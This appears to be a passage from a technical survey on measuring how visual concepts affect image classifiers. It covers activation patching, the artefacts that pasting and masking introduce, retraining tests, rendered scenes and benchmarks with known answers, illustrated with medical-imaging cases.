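In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu take the replacement activations from a second image, identical except for the cue, instead of using concept vectors. For Waterbirds, the second image shows the same bird in the same place, with the background changed from water to land or the reverse. The other main dataset, UrbanCars, shows cars with two misleading cues, the background and an object beside the car. The researchers built these pictures from separate parts, so they could swap the background or leave out the object without changing the car.

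They run the classifier on both images and store the activations at each layer, $h_l^+$ with the cue and $h_l^-$ without it. A mask $M_l$ marks the positions in the layer that correspond to the cue's place in the image. At one layer at a time, they replace only those positions:

$$\tilde{h}_l = (1 - M_l) \odot h_l^+ + M_l \odot h_l^-$$

The remaining layers then produce a new logit $z_{l,c}^{\text{wd}}$ for the class $c$ that the classifier originally predicted. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that this replacement removes:

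$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}^{\text{wd}}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\backslash q})}$$

Suppose the logit is 6 for the original image and 4 for the image without the cue. If replacing the cue's positions at some layer gives 4.5, withdrawability at that layer is (6 − 4.5)/(6 − 4) = 0.75.

A second measure, locality, tells how much of the difference between the two runs remains at the cue's original place. With $u$ standing for a position in the layer,

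$$L_l = \frac{\sum_u M_l(u)\,\|h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u)\|}{\sum_u \|h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u)\|}$$

If the differences add up to 10 and the cue's positions account for 4 of that, locality is 0.4.

Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 at 17 points and a vision transformer at 13. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the logit by at least 0.5, about half of those that passed their quality checks. Locality usually fell first, in 80% to 89% of the pairs for which they could date both changes. Withdrawability fell later. They say that a cue is locked in once withdrawability drops to 0.2 or below and stays there for three tested layers in a row, which happened in 86% to 93% of pairs. The median depth at which it began, as a fraction of the network, was:

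| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | 0.66 | 0.62 |

These depths depend on the threshold. The median depth, averaged over the four cases, was 0.62, but it was 0.69 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.56 with a threshold of 0.3. Enlarging the mask also made the median deeper. However, the order in which images locked in was fairly stable. When the researchers chose the replacement backgrounds differently, the new depths for 2,312 pairs had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original ones.

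They ran several controls, including one that swapped a background for another of the same kind, such as water for water. This serves as a control patch, since the edit is equally large but the cue stays. Neither this swap nor replacing random positions produced the same pattern. Replacing positions next to the cue had an intermediate effect, probably because neighbouring positions share information.

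The lock-in test finds the depth at which the cue's effect no longer passes mainly through the cue's original positions. This does not mean that the effect has become permanent. Replacing all the activations of a layer would give a withdrawability of exactly 1 at any depth, because the rest of the network would then receive the same input as for the image without the cue. In the transformer, some loss of control is unavoidable. The standard version makes its final prediction from one special token that belongs to no part of the image, and the mask always leaves this token out, so replacing the other tokens after the last block can't change the prediction.

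Analysts should therefore make local edits early in the network. Replacing a cue's activations three-quarters of the way through would often show almost no effect, even if the cue drives the decision.

### Removing the cue from the image or from the network

Wang and Lu also turned the measurement into a correction called Evidence Reset. One small network takes the image and the cue's mask and selects a layer, usually before lock-in. Another fills in the cue's positions at that layer from the surrounding activations, so the method needs no second image after training. They compared it with removing the cue from the image and with resetting every image at the same layer.

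Their measure of what remains of the cue is the normalised residual,

$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}(p^{\text{corrected}},\ p^-)}{\mathrm{JS}(p^+,\ p^-)}$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the predictions with and without the cue. A value of 0 means that the corrected prediction matches the one for the image without the cue. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the least favourable combination of class and cue, and matching-cue accuracy covers images whose cues agree with the class. The figures are averages over the two networks:

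| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Matching-cue accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no correction | 75.8% | 98.1% | 0.89 |
| Waterbirds, removal from the image | 85.7% | 93.0% | 0.36 |
| Waterbirds, reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.9% | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds, Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 0.14 |
| UrbanCars, no correction | 47.7% | 98.3% | 0.92 |
| UrbanCars, removal from the image | 63.8% | 90.7% | 0.41 |
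| UrbanCars, reset at one fixed layer | 73.9% | 96.1% | 0.30 |
| UrbanCars, Evidence Reset | 77.3% | 96.5% | 0.17 |

Removing the cue from the image should give a residual of exactly 0, because the formula compares the prediction with the one for the image without the cue, but the reported residuals are 0.36 and 0.41. The uncorrected classifier should score 1, as it does in the paper's appendix, but here it scores 0.89 and 0.92. The researchers may have used different edited images for the correction and the reference, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancies.

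The table also does not show that removing a cue from an image is a poor way to measure its effect. An ordinary classifier processes each image independently, so a background missing from its input cannot affect its output. Evidence Reset has an advantage in accuracy because it is trained with the correct labels, while the classifier that receives the edited images is left unchanged. If the test swapped backgrounds as the main experiment did, removal would have given many waterbirds a misleading land background, which could by itself explain the lower matching-cue accuracy.

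### Readable, unreadable and used

*Representation Is Not Reliance* argues that a model can represent a concept without relying on it, and tests this by moving concepts between two models. The first model used certain patterns as a shortcut. Those patterns stayed separable in a second model trained without the shortcut, and became predictive there again when Gröbner and colleagues restored the biased data. Weakening the image regions that carried the patterns changed how much the first model's predictions relied on them.

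Fel and colleagues produced networks that represent a concept but hardly use it in their decisions. They trained DINOv2 on images of birds whose background always matched their class, and penalised any sensitivity of the output to the background direction. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. With three of the penalties, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly, so a probe would have found the background as easily as before.

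Networks not trained this way also contain such concepts. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, extracted 16 concepts from a detector of manipulated faces and measured their influence with a score they also call RCAV. A concept around the mouth scored 0.97 for "fake", while one that mostly marked the background scored 0.03 for "fake" and −0.13 for "real".

The opposite case, a concept that no linear probe can read but that still affects the decision, is harder to demonstrate. In their appendix, Wang and Lu applied INLP and LEACE to the same frozen classifiers, after balancing the fitting data so that the erased direction would not contain the class. They then trained a linear probe to detect the cue in the second-to-last layer, where guessing gives 50%:

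| Intervention | Probe accuracy | Residual | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 | 61.8% |
| INLP at the cue's positions | 51.8% | 0.31 | 81.8% |
| LEACE at the cue's positions | 50.9% | 0.28 | 82.6% |
| LEACE at all positions | 50.4% | 0.27 | 82.1% |
| Activations from the matched image, fixed layer | 55.2% | 0.19 | 84.2% |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7% | 0.16 | 85.6% |

LEACE made the cue almost undetectable. Replacing the activations with those from the matched image left the cue slightly easier to detect, but brought the predictions closer to the cue-free ones than LEACE did. The researchers therefore could not tell from a probe's accuracy which intervention had best undone the cue's effect.

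They attribute the remaining 0.27 or 0.28 to cue information in a non-linear form or in other parts of the network. But this residual measures only a distance, so it would also rise if LEACE damaged information about the bird or the car. Accuracy on images with matching cues did fall, from 98.2% to 95.4%, when LEACE covered all positions. The comparison doesn't include erasing random directions, which would show how much damage any erasure of that size does.

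It also matters which layer is probed. The classifier's last step is linear, so if no linear predictor can detect the cue in the second-to-last layer, the average logits must be the same with and without it, though the cue could still raise the logit for some images and lower it for others. At an earlier layer, even the average can depend on a cue that linear probes miss, because later layers can make a non-linear code linear again, as they did in DINOv2.

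## Controlled inputs against realistic ones

Pasting, hiding, generating and erasing all measure how a classifier's score changes when an analyst intervenes. A hospital that is thinking of buying a retinal classifier wants to know how cotton-wool spots affect the output for patients whose photographs nobody has edited. To get from the edited photographs to the patients, the analyst has to accept three premises:

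1. The edit changes only the concept.
2. The classifier treats the edited image as it would treat a natural image with that concept.
3. The contexts in the test resemble those in ordinary use.

If all three are true, the measured effect holds when the classifier is used on patients. If any is false, the measurement still describes how the classifier responds to the edited images, but the effect in patients could be larger, smaller or absent.

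### Paste edges and inserted lesions

The usual objection to the claim that an edit changes only the concept is that a pasted object brings its outline with it. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, showed how much a network can make of that outline. They wanted to train an object detector, a network that finds and names the objects in a picture, to recognise 11 grocery products in a kitchen. Instead of photographing the products there, they cut them out of existing photographs, pasted them into other scenes and trained the detector on the results. They then tested it on real kitchen photographs, using a measure of precision that runs from 0 to 100:

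| Blending in the training pictures | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| Each scene repeated with different methods | 73.7 |

When trained on unblended pictures, the detector partly learned to rely on the paste edge, which real products don't have. When the same scene appeared several times with different edges, the edge was no longer a useful cue, so the detector had to learn what the products looked like.

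Dwibedi and colleagues write that blending improves performance, but in their results Poisson blending, which adjusts an object's colours to run smoothly into the surroundings, did 7.5 points worse than no blending. For a bag of rice, precision fell from 57.7 to 20.7. *DeePaste* (2021) suggests that this is because the method often hides large parts of the object. Blending a lesion too thoroughly may therefore remove some of the concept along with the edge. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) repeated the comparison and found that unblended pasting did worst and a mixture of methods best, while the individual blending methods hardly differed.

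These experiments trained detectors on pasted pictures, whereas a paste test runs an already trained classifier on them. A classifier that has only seen natural photographs hasn't had the chance to learn that a paste edge signals an object, so it may be less sensitive to one, but the edge can still affect its output. Comparing the results from different blending methods is a convenient way to check for this. If a spot raises the "diseased" logit by 0.9 with a hard edge and by 0.3 with a soft one, most of the effect depends on the edge, and the analyst should report that.

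Medical imaging has a gentler way to insert a lesion. *Model-based image restoration targeting higher-dose digital mammography* describes adding clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, to 100 mammograms. The researchers multiplied the original pixels by a factor instead of replacing them:

$$Z(i) = Z_0(i)\,\big(1 - c\,S(i)\big)$$

Here $Z_0(i)$ is the original value of pixel $i$, $S$ is a mask that marks the cluster, and $c$ is the contrast. With a contrast of 10%, a pixel of 1,000 becomes 900 where the mask is 1 and 980 where it is 0.2, so the deposit can fade out gradually and the breast tissue stays visible through it. The researchers made copies of the same 100 mammograms with contrasts from 20% down to 1%, keeping the cluster in the same place. They used the copies to test radiologists, but an analyst could run a classifier on them and plot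 its score against the contrast.

Radiologists have also found inserted lesions hard to detect as insertions. In *Seamless lesion insertion in digital mammography*, Pezeshk, Petrick and Sahiner (2016) moved real masses and microcalcification clusters from one mammogram to another, and radiologists could not reliably tell them from original ones. In *Evaluation of a projection-domain lung nodule insertion technique in thoracic computed tomography* (2017), two experienced radiologists and two residents rated the realism of 32 inserted and 32 original lung nodules and had difficulty telling them apart. The researchers had inserted the nodules into the scanner's raw measurements before the software computed the image, so any noise or streaks from that computation would affect both kinds of nodule.

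A classifier may react to traces that a radiologist can't see, so a test on a machine is more relevant here than a test on radiologists. In *Computational insertion of microcalcification clusters on mammograms*, Ghanian, Pezeshk and colleagues (2018) ran a commercial detection program on the mammograms of 68 patients, with native clusters and with inserted ones. The program found the cluster in 58 of the 68 cases both times. By image, it found 72.3% of the native clusters and 67.6% of the inserted ones, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 11.6). That interval is consistent with no difference, but also with one of more than ten points. The result is good support for this one careful technique, but not for cutting out a lesion and pasting it by hand.

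### Blank regions that resemble crosswords

Even an insert without a visible edge may make the picture unlike anything in the classifier's training data, a problem known as distribution shift. A control patch only partly corrects for this, because the edit may also change how strongly the network responds to the concept. Suppose a real spot would raise the logit by 0.9, but something unnatural about the edited picture halves the network's response to the spot. The corrected effect is then 0.45, and the error can't be detected from the control scores.

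The clearest evidence of such a shift comes from experiments that hide parts of an image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs. When they covered a random half of each photograph, a ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions also changed quickly when they covered the least relevant squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most predictions had little to do with what was still visible. If an analyst blacks out a concept and the score falls, the drop may therefore be due in part to the black squares themselves.

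This bias was strong enough to make LIME, a popular explanation method, unreliable. LIME masks regions of an image in random combinations and scores each region by its influence on the output. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours for the masked regions. For the ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random choices would. Blacking out the top-ranked regions also changed the network's answer no faster than blacking out random ones.

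With a vision transformer, the analyst can avoid the problem by leaving out the tokens for the hidden patches instead of painting over them. When a small transformer was tested this way, its prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. But a concept seldom fills whole patches, so removing its patches also removes some context. The remaining tokens also contain position information, so the network could in principle still infer the shape of the gap.

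Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) proposed layer masking for convolutional networks in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. At each layer, the method fills a narrow strip inside the hidden region with the average of the neighbouring values, so that the filters don't respond to a sudden edge, and passes the mask to the next layer. They tested it by removing random squares from photographs until nothing was left. A ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all amounts of removal, was 58% with layer masking, 24% with grey squares and 18% with black ones.

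The researchers also found that masking an object can make its measured effect too small or too large. A black mask cut exactly around a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so the network's prediction may not change, and the measured effect is then too small. When they blacked out a prairie grouse, the network often predicted "black grouse", a different bird, which makes the measured effect on the original class too large. Training on images with grey patches, as some newer recipes do, made a ResNet-50 much less affected by grey masks, but it still used the shape of the mask for some classes, including sunglasses. The bias that Jain and colleagues measured in 2022 may therefore be smaller in networks trained this way, but an analyst can't assume it is gone.

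### Retraining on edited images

If a network makes mistakes because it has never seen edited images, one remedy is to train it on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which evaluates methods that rate the importance of each pixel. In both the training and test images, the analyst replaces the highest-rated pixels with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch and records its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy is supposed to indicate better ratings.

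Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. So about 63 of the 76 points were lost because the altered images differed from the original network's training images, and the other 13 because of missing information that retraining could not make up for.

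Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained well over a thousand networks, five for each combination of 18 ways of rating pixels, three datasets and several levels of removal. A more serious drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one under test. Suppose the hospital's classifier relies heavily on cotton-wool spots. If the analyst hides the spots in every training photograph and retrains, the new network can learn to use bleeding instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The test would then show that the spots carry little information beyond what bleeding provides, but not whether the hospital's classifier uses them.

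Hooker and colleagues reply that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give reason to doubt this. They covered half of each image in a set of bird photographs without consulting any network. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. The rectangle therefore scores better under ROAR, although neither choice contains any information about a network. This is presumably because the pixels around a scattered missing one provide much the same information.

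In a 2026 version of the paper, blurring a map of pixel ratings improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and its score on ROAD, a later variant, in 78 of 81. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it makes the masks more compact. An analyst who compares two concepts by hiding them should therefore be wary if one forms a solid block, like a car, and the other is scattered, like freckles.

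A developer who has not yet finished the classifier can train it to handle masking. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares missing, and it then changed its answers much less under masking. If the hospital uses that same network, the analyst's measurements apply to the classifier in use. For a classifier that already exists, a better option is to make the edited input more natural. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tried this in 2026 by regenerating video features instead of blanking them out.

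### Objects in unlikely places

Even a perfect edit may put the concept somewhere it never occurs. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A leading object detector of the time missed the elephant at some positions, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. The detector's output also changed for objects that the elephant did not touch. It no longer detected a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

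The researchers then slid pasted objects across 29 photographs in small steps. By a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of the positions. The share was 4.5% when they counted only positions where it covered none of the original objects, so covering them was the main cause of the disturbance but not the only one.

The oddity of an elephant in a living room may not explain why the detectors failed. Rosenfeld and colleagues got similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph, where the combination of objects was already familiar. In one of these pictures, the detector labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television. The researchers name the sharp edges of the cut-outs as another possible cause, but they had no control patches to test this. The experiment shows that a pasted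 object can affect detections far from where it is placed, but it doesn't separate the effect of an implausible context from that of a crude edit.

More recent networks are still sensitive to placement. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors that look for whatever a written prompt describes, using a generative model to draw objects, such as a robot, at random positions on a road. Grounding DINO, one of these detectors, missed the objects in clusters of neighbouring positions, and the clusters were in different places in different scenes. Other models and prompts gave the same pattern. Hard paste edges are a less likely explanation here because a generative model blends each object into the road. All 35 image classifiers that Bersch and colleagues tested in 2026 lost accuracy as the object and the background became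 less alike.

To meet this objection, the analyst can use positions and sizes at which the concept really occurs, for example by copying them from photographs in which doctors have outlined the lesions. Size needs particular care because it affects what a network learns. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class. When the circle was four times as large by their measure, the network favoured the circle even if its colour was the less reliable cue. A lesion that is tiny in patients may thus have little influence on a network, and an analyst who pastes it in at several times its natural size could report an effect that does not occur in patients.

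### What realism costs

Natural photographs, or edits that look like them, are the obvious way to satisfy the last two premises, but they make it harder to hold the context fixed. Natural photographs of the concept also include the things that usually appear with it, and an edit that makes the picture plausible again often does so by changing the context, as when the generators added beards to ageing women's faces.

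Suppose that 98 of every 100 patients with cotton-wool spots also have bleeding, compared with 30 of every 100 patients without spots. Take the invented network from the crossed experiment. Its score, the "diseased" logit minus the "healthy" logit, is −1.5 for a clear retina, −0.6 with spots alone, 1.5 with bleeding alone and 1.7 with both. An analyst could credit the spots with four different effects:

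| Comparison | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Unedited photographs with spots and without them | 2.25 |
| Clear retinas before and after adding spots and bleeding | 3.2 |
| Clear retinas before and after adding spots alone | 0.9 |
| Bleeding retinas before and after adding spots | 0.2 |

The most natural-looking comparisons produce the largest errors. Unedited photographs have no paste edges or strange contexts, but bleeding accounts for most of the 2.25. Adding bleeding along with the spots makes a clear retina look like a typical patient's, but it increases the error further.

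Pasting spots into retinas that already bleed does much better. The context is the usual one for this lesion, and it stays the same in both versions. For patients with spots, the average effect is

$$0.98 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.9 \approx 0.21$$

so the 0.9 from clear retinas is more than four times too high as a description of these patients as a group. The analyst would have made this mistake with a flawless edit, purely through the choice of images.

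The test on clear retinas is still useful. Two in every 100 patients with spots have no bleeding, and the network gives them a score of −0.6, which means "healthy". In a test on unedited photographs, the network would correctly label 98% of the patients with spots as diseased, and the other 2% would be easy to miss. Pasting spots into 50 clear retinas shows that the network misses spots when there is no bleeding. An implausible picture can therefore represent a rare patient, and a hospital that wants to avoid missed diagnoses may care more about the result on clear retinas than about the average.

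The network was trained on few retinas with spots alone, so its training does little to determine how it scores them. Two networks that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs could score such a retina quite differently. The analyst therefore has to repeat the test for each network, and should report the effects with and without bleeding separately, along with how common each case is.

### Photographing the same object twice

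Control and realism are easiest to combine when researchers can physically change the concept and photograph the same object before and after. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) did this for the violet ink that doctors use to mark skin lesions. The researchers tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. According to the abstract, they took successive images of the same 130 lesions with and without ink from a surgical marker, so the ink was on the skin rather than added digitally. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

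| Images | Melanomas recognised (of 23) | Benign moles recognised (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% |

The ink raised the melanoma scores, and the number of benign moles that the network called melanomas rose from 17 to 58. The 95% interval for the share of benign moles it classified correctly was 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with ink. The researchers suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training data, in which case the network would be using it as a shortcut.

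This design meets all three premises unusually well. Each lesion is compared with itself, real ink leaves none of the edges that pasting a mark into an image can leave, and marked skin is a realistic input in a clinic. The main weakness is that two photographs of one mole can also differ in focus, angle or lighting. A second unmarked photograph of each mole would have shown how much the score varies between shots, although such variation is very unlikely to explain why the network classified 41 more benign moles as melanomas.

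The cropped images are less well controlled. If cropping had only removed the ink, the network should have recognised about 84% of the benign moles again, but it recognised 97.2%. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the mole fill more of the picture, and either change may have helped. Comparing only the marked and cropped versions would have given an ink effect of 51 percentage points, rather than the 38 found with the paired photographs. Cropping the unmarked photographs too would have separated the effect of cropping from that of the ink.

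Most concepts are harder to add than ink. Researchers can't give a patient a haemorrhage to test a classifier, and photographs taken before and after an illness differ in many other ways. Sometimes they can use a physical model of the body instead. *Part-solid pulmonary nodule phantoms with realistic morphology and densities by stereolithography-based 3D-printing* describes printed lung nodules that researchers fixed inside an artificial chest and scanned with a hospital CT scanner. They then asked 17 radiologists to distinguish the printed nodules from patients' nodules. An analyst could scan the same chest with and without a nodule and run a classifier on both scans. The nodule wouldn't have to be blended into the image digitally, but the artificial chest might look different from the scans the classifier was trained on.

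### Rendered scenes

In a rendered scene, a program computes the picture from a three-dimensional model. When the analyst adds a car to the model, the program also computes its shadow, its reflection and the part of the bicycle that it hides. Nothing else in the scene changes, so the edit is cleaner than any cut-out. The analyst can also render the car without its shadow to measure how much of the effect comes from the shadow.

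Medical researchers can start from a real patient's scan and render only the final image. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* inserted nodules 8 to 20 millimetres wide into 21 nodule-free CT scans and calculated 201 X-ray images from the results. Each image contained zero to three nodules, 370 in total, and the researchers knew the size and position of every one when they compared a network with radiologists. Because they added the nodules to the three-dimensional scans, the ribs and heart could overlap with them as they would in a patient. Rendering the same scan without the nodule would give the matching image for a paste test.

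The drawback is that the whole picture, not just the insert, may now look unfamiliar to the classifier. Dwibedi and colleagues note that networks trained on rendered scenes have trouble with real photographs because the two kinds of image have different statistics, and a classifier trained on photographs may have the same trouble with rendered scenes. *Virtual Clinical Trials in Medical Imaging System Evaluation and Optimisation* reports a somewhat encouraging result. It simulated both the breast and the lesions, and the detection performance it calculated was within 4% of the results of a published study with human readers. However, that agreement concerns how well people detect lesions, and a network may react to details of the simulation that people ignore.

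Before relying on rendered scenes, an analyst can check whether the classifier treats them like photographs. If it recognises rendered cars much less often than photographed ones, it does not. Similar accuracy is a better sign but not enough, since the classifier could be using different cues in each. A stronger check is to photograph a few real streets from a fixed camera, with and without a car, render the same scenes, and compare how much the car changes the classifier's output in the photographs and in the renders. If the changes agree, the analyst has some grounds for using rendered scenes to test the many combinations that would be too slow or dangerous to stage.

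## Checking that a test measures what it claims

An analyst can run a classifier on two versions of a street image, one with a car and one without, and measure exactly how much the scores differ. But the car may not have caused all of that difference, and cars in ordinary photographs may not have the same effect. Nobody knows the true concept effects of a classifier trained on natural images, so an analyst who measures an effect of 0.9 for cotton-wool spots can't check it against a correct value.

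Researchers can run a known-answer test, in which they try the method on a case built so that they know the correct result. They can also check whether a result behaves as any correct measurement would, for instance by staying near zero for a concept that cannot affect the classifier's decision. Failing a check usually reveals a fault in the method or the set-up, but a pass rules out only the faults that the check could have detected.

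### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced BAM, a set of images and networks for testing explanation methods. They tested TCAV and other methods, most of which produce saliency maps that score each pixel's importance to the decision.

They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. With 1,000 pictures for every pairing, 100,000 in all, the object gave no clue to the scene. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, and measured the accuracy of each:

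| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the object matters far more to the object network than to the scene network. BAM relies on this ranking and does not provide the exact size of either effect.

Yang and Kim defined three metrics. The model contrast score is the average importance $G_c$ that a method gives to the object in the object network $f_o$, minus the average it gives to the same object in the scene network $f_s$:

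$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_o) - G_c(f_s)$$

A good method should produce a large difference. If the metric had only rewarded low importance in the scene network, a useless method that gave every pixel zero importance would have scored well.

The input dependence rate uses the scene network alone. Removing the object made this network more confident about most pictures (86.7% of them according to the text, 79.5% according to the table), so the object should be less important than the scenery it covers. The rate is the share of pictures in which the method gives the region a lower value when it contains the object than when it shows the original scenery. Random regions score about 50%.

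The input independence rate uses a dog-shaped insert optimised to barely change any of the network's outputs. In one example, the insert moved the output vector by a distance of 0.2, while the vector's length was 31.9. A method passes on a picture if the importance it assigns to the region changes by less than 10% when the dog appears.

TCAV had the highest model contrast score, just ahead of GradCAM, a saliency method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. GradCAM and plain pixel gradients gave the fewest false positives on the other two metrics. Most of the remaining methods gave the dog-shaped insert much more importance in over 80% of the pictures, although it had almost no influence on the outputs. But plain gradients had a low model contrast score, so a method that avoids false positives may still distinguish two networks poorly.

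Yang and Kim could apply only the model contrast score to TCAV, because TCAV describes a whole class rather than a single picture. The test conditions were also favourable, because the images for the "dog" vector came from scenes in which dogs were equally common, which left the vector little context to pick up. BAM therefore shows that TCAV can distinguish a network that uses dogs from one that mostly ignores them, but not that TCAV would give an irrelevant dog a score that marks it as irrelevant.

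Later results on the same kind of picture suggest that a TCAV score might not show how strongly a classifier relies on a concept. In the bathroom and shower scenes of Goyal and colleagues, TCAV ranked the four classifiers in the right order, with scores from 0.723 to 1.000. But the classifier that scored 0.723 had a true effect of only 0.130, so reading its score as a sign of strong reliance would have been wrong.

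BAM also includes ten scene networks, for which Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every picture of one class, two classes and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests helps a network recognize them, but it stops helping if every class has one. When Yang and Kim removed the dog from the bamboo forests to confirm this, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points for the six networks with the dog in one to six classes, and by no more than two points for the other four. TCAV's contrast scores had the highest correlation with these drops. However, the drops mostly fall into two groups, so a method could get a high correlation merely by separating the first six networks from the last four.

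### Captions of controlled reliability

Kim and colleagues had already tested TCAV with a shortcut they created. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each on captions with a different error rate. Every cab had the word "cab" at the bottom when the error rate was zero. At a rate of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one.

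A network could learn to use the caption, the object, or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been able to use the object. The researchers also made one concept vector from pictures of the class and another from captions with all the other pixels shuffled.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the object than on the caption, however often the captions were wrong, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and TCAV's score for the object both rose as the captions became less reliable.

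The researchers call their reference approximate. It can miss the caption's effect, because a network that could use either the caption or the picture would keep its accuracy without captions, even if a wrong caption could change its answer. They could have measured that effect by replacing "cab" with "cucumber" on the same picture and comparing the scores. They also removed the context from the caption examples by shuffling the pixels outside the caption, but an analyst who collects photographs of lesions cannot do this.

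### Separating the object from the shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a more varied test. They pasted small grey pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the type of garment, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. With ten classes, chance alone would give a 10% match.

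They could then show a trained network the garment alone or the shortcut alone. Their measure of reliance is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{garment only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

If a network names 60% of the garments correctly from the garment alone and 80% from the shortcut alone, $\Phi$ is −20 percentage points. A ResNet-18 depended mainly on the coloured square even when the square matched only half of the training pictures. It depended mainly on backgrounds or colour casts only when the match was strong. Networks therefore do not always use a planted shortcut, and researchers have to confirm that the network learned it before they treat it as the right answer.

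This reference also has limits. A garment on a plain background is an unfamiliar input, so low accuracy may be due partly to distribution shift. The accuracies also measure how well the classifier does with each cue alone, not how much the shortcut adds when the garment is visible. Since a program assembles the pictures, researchers could measure the concept effect itself by putting every possible square beside the same garment and averaging the changes in score.

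Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used both planted artefacts and ones that already occur in medical images. They added a microscope-like black circle to skin photographs of melanomas, a timestamp to images of diseased digestive tracts, and extra brightness to chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The natural artefacts included plasters, rulers and ink in skin photographs, and pacemakers in X-rays.

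The researchers know which images contain the planted artefacts and can add them to any other image, but they rely on human labels for the natural ones. When they used a concept vector for rulers to rank photographs labelled as ruler-free, the examples they inspected near the top did contain rulers. They found the same for pacemakers. A method can therefore appear to make mistakes when the labels are wrong.

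Even when researchers plant an artefact in the images, a network may learn a different concept from the one they intended. The networks responded mainly to the border of the black circle rather than its whole area. An analyst who treated the whole area as the right answer would have given a low score to an explanation that correctly highlighted the border.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a concept that should have a large effect, and a negative control is one that should have none. Goyal and colleagues proposed one of each for their image generator and reported the results for coloured digits.

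For the positive control, they used the label itself as the concept. They asked the generator to turn a 3 into a 7, for example, and compared the classifier's outputs. Their measure was the absolute change in probability, averaged over the ten classes. A perfect change moves a probability of 1 from one class to another, so the largest possible result is

$$\frac{|0-1| + |1-0| + 8 \times 0}{10} = 0.2$$

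The result was 0.152, about three-quarters of the ceiling. A result near zero would have suggested that the generator could not draw the requested digit, and a small effect for any other concept would then have meant little. The result shows that the generator can make a change the classifier recognises, but it does not show that the generator leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

The negative control was a dummy concept, assigned to each image with probability 0.5 regardless of the digit. Its measured effect was 0.003. A much larger value would have meant that the procedure produced spurious effects.

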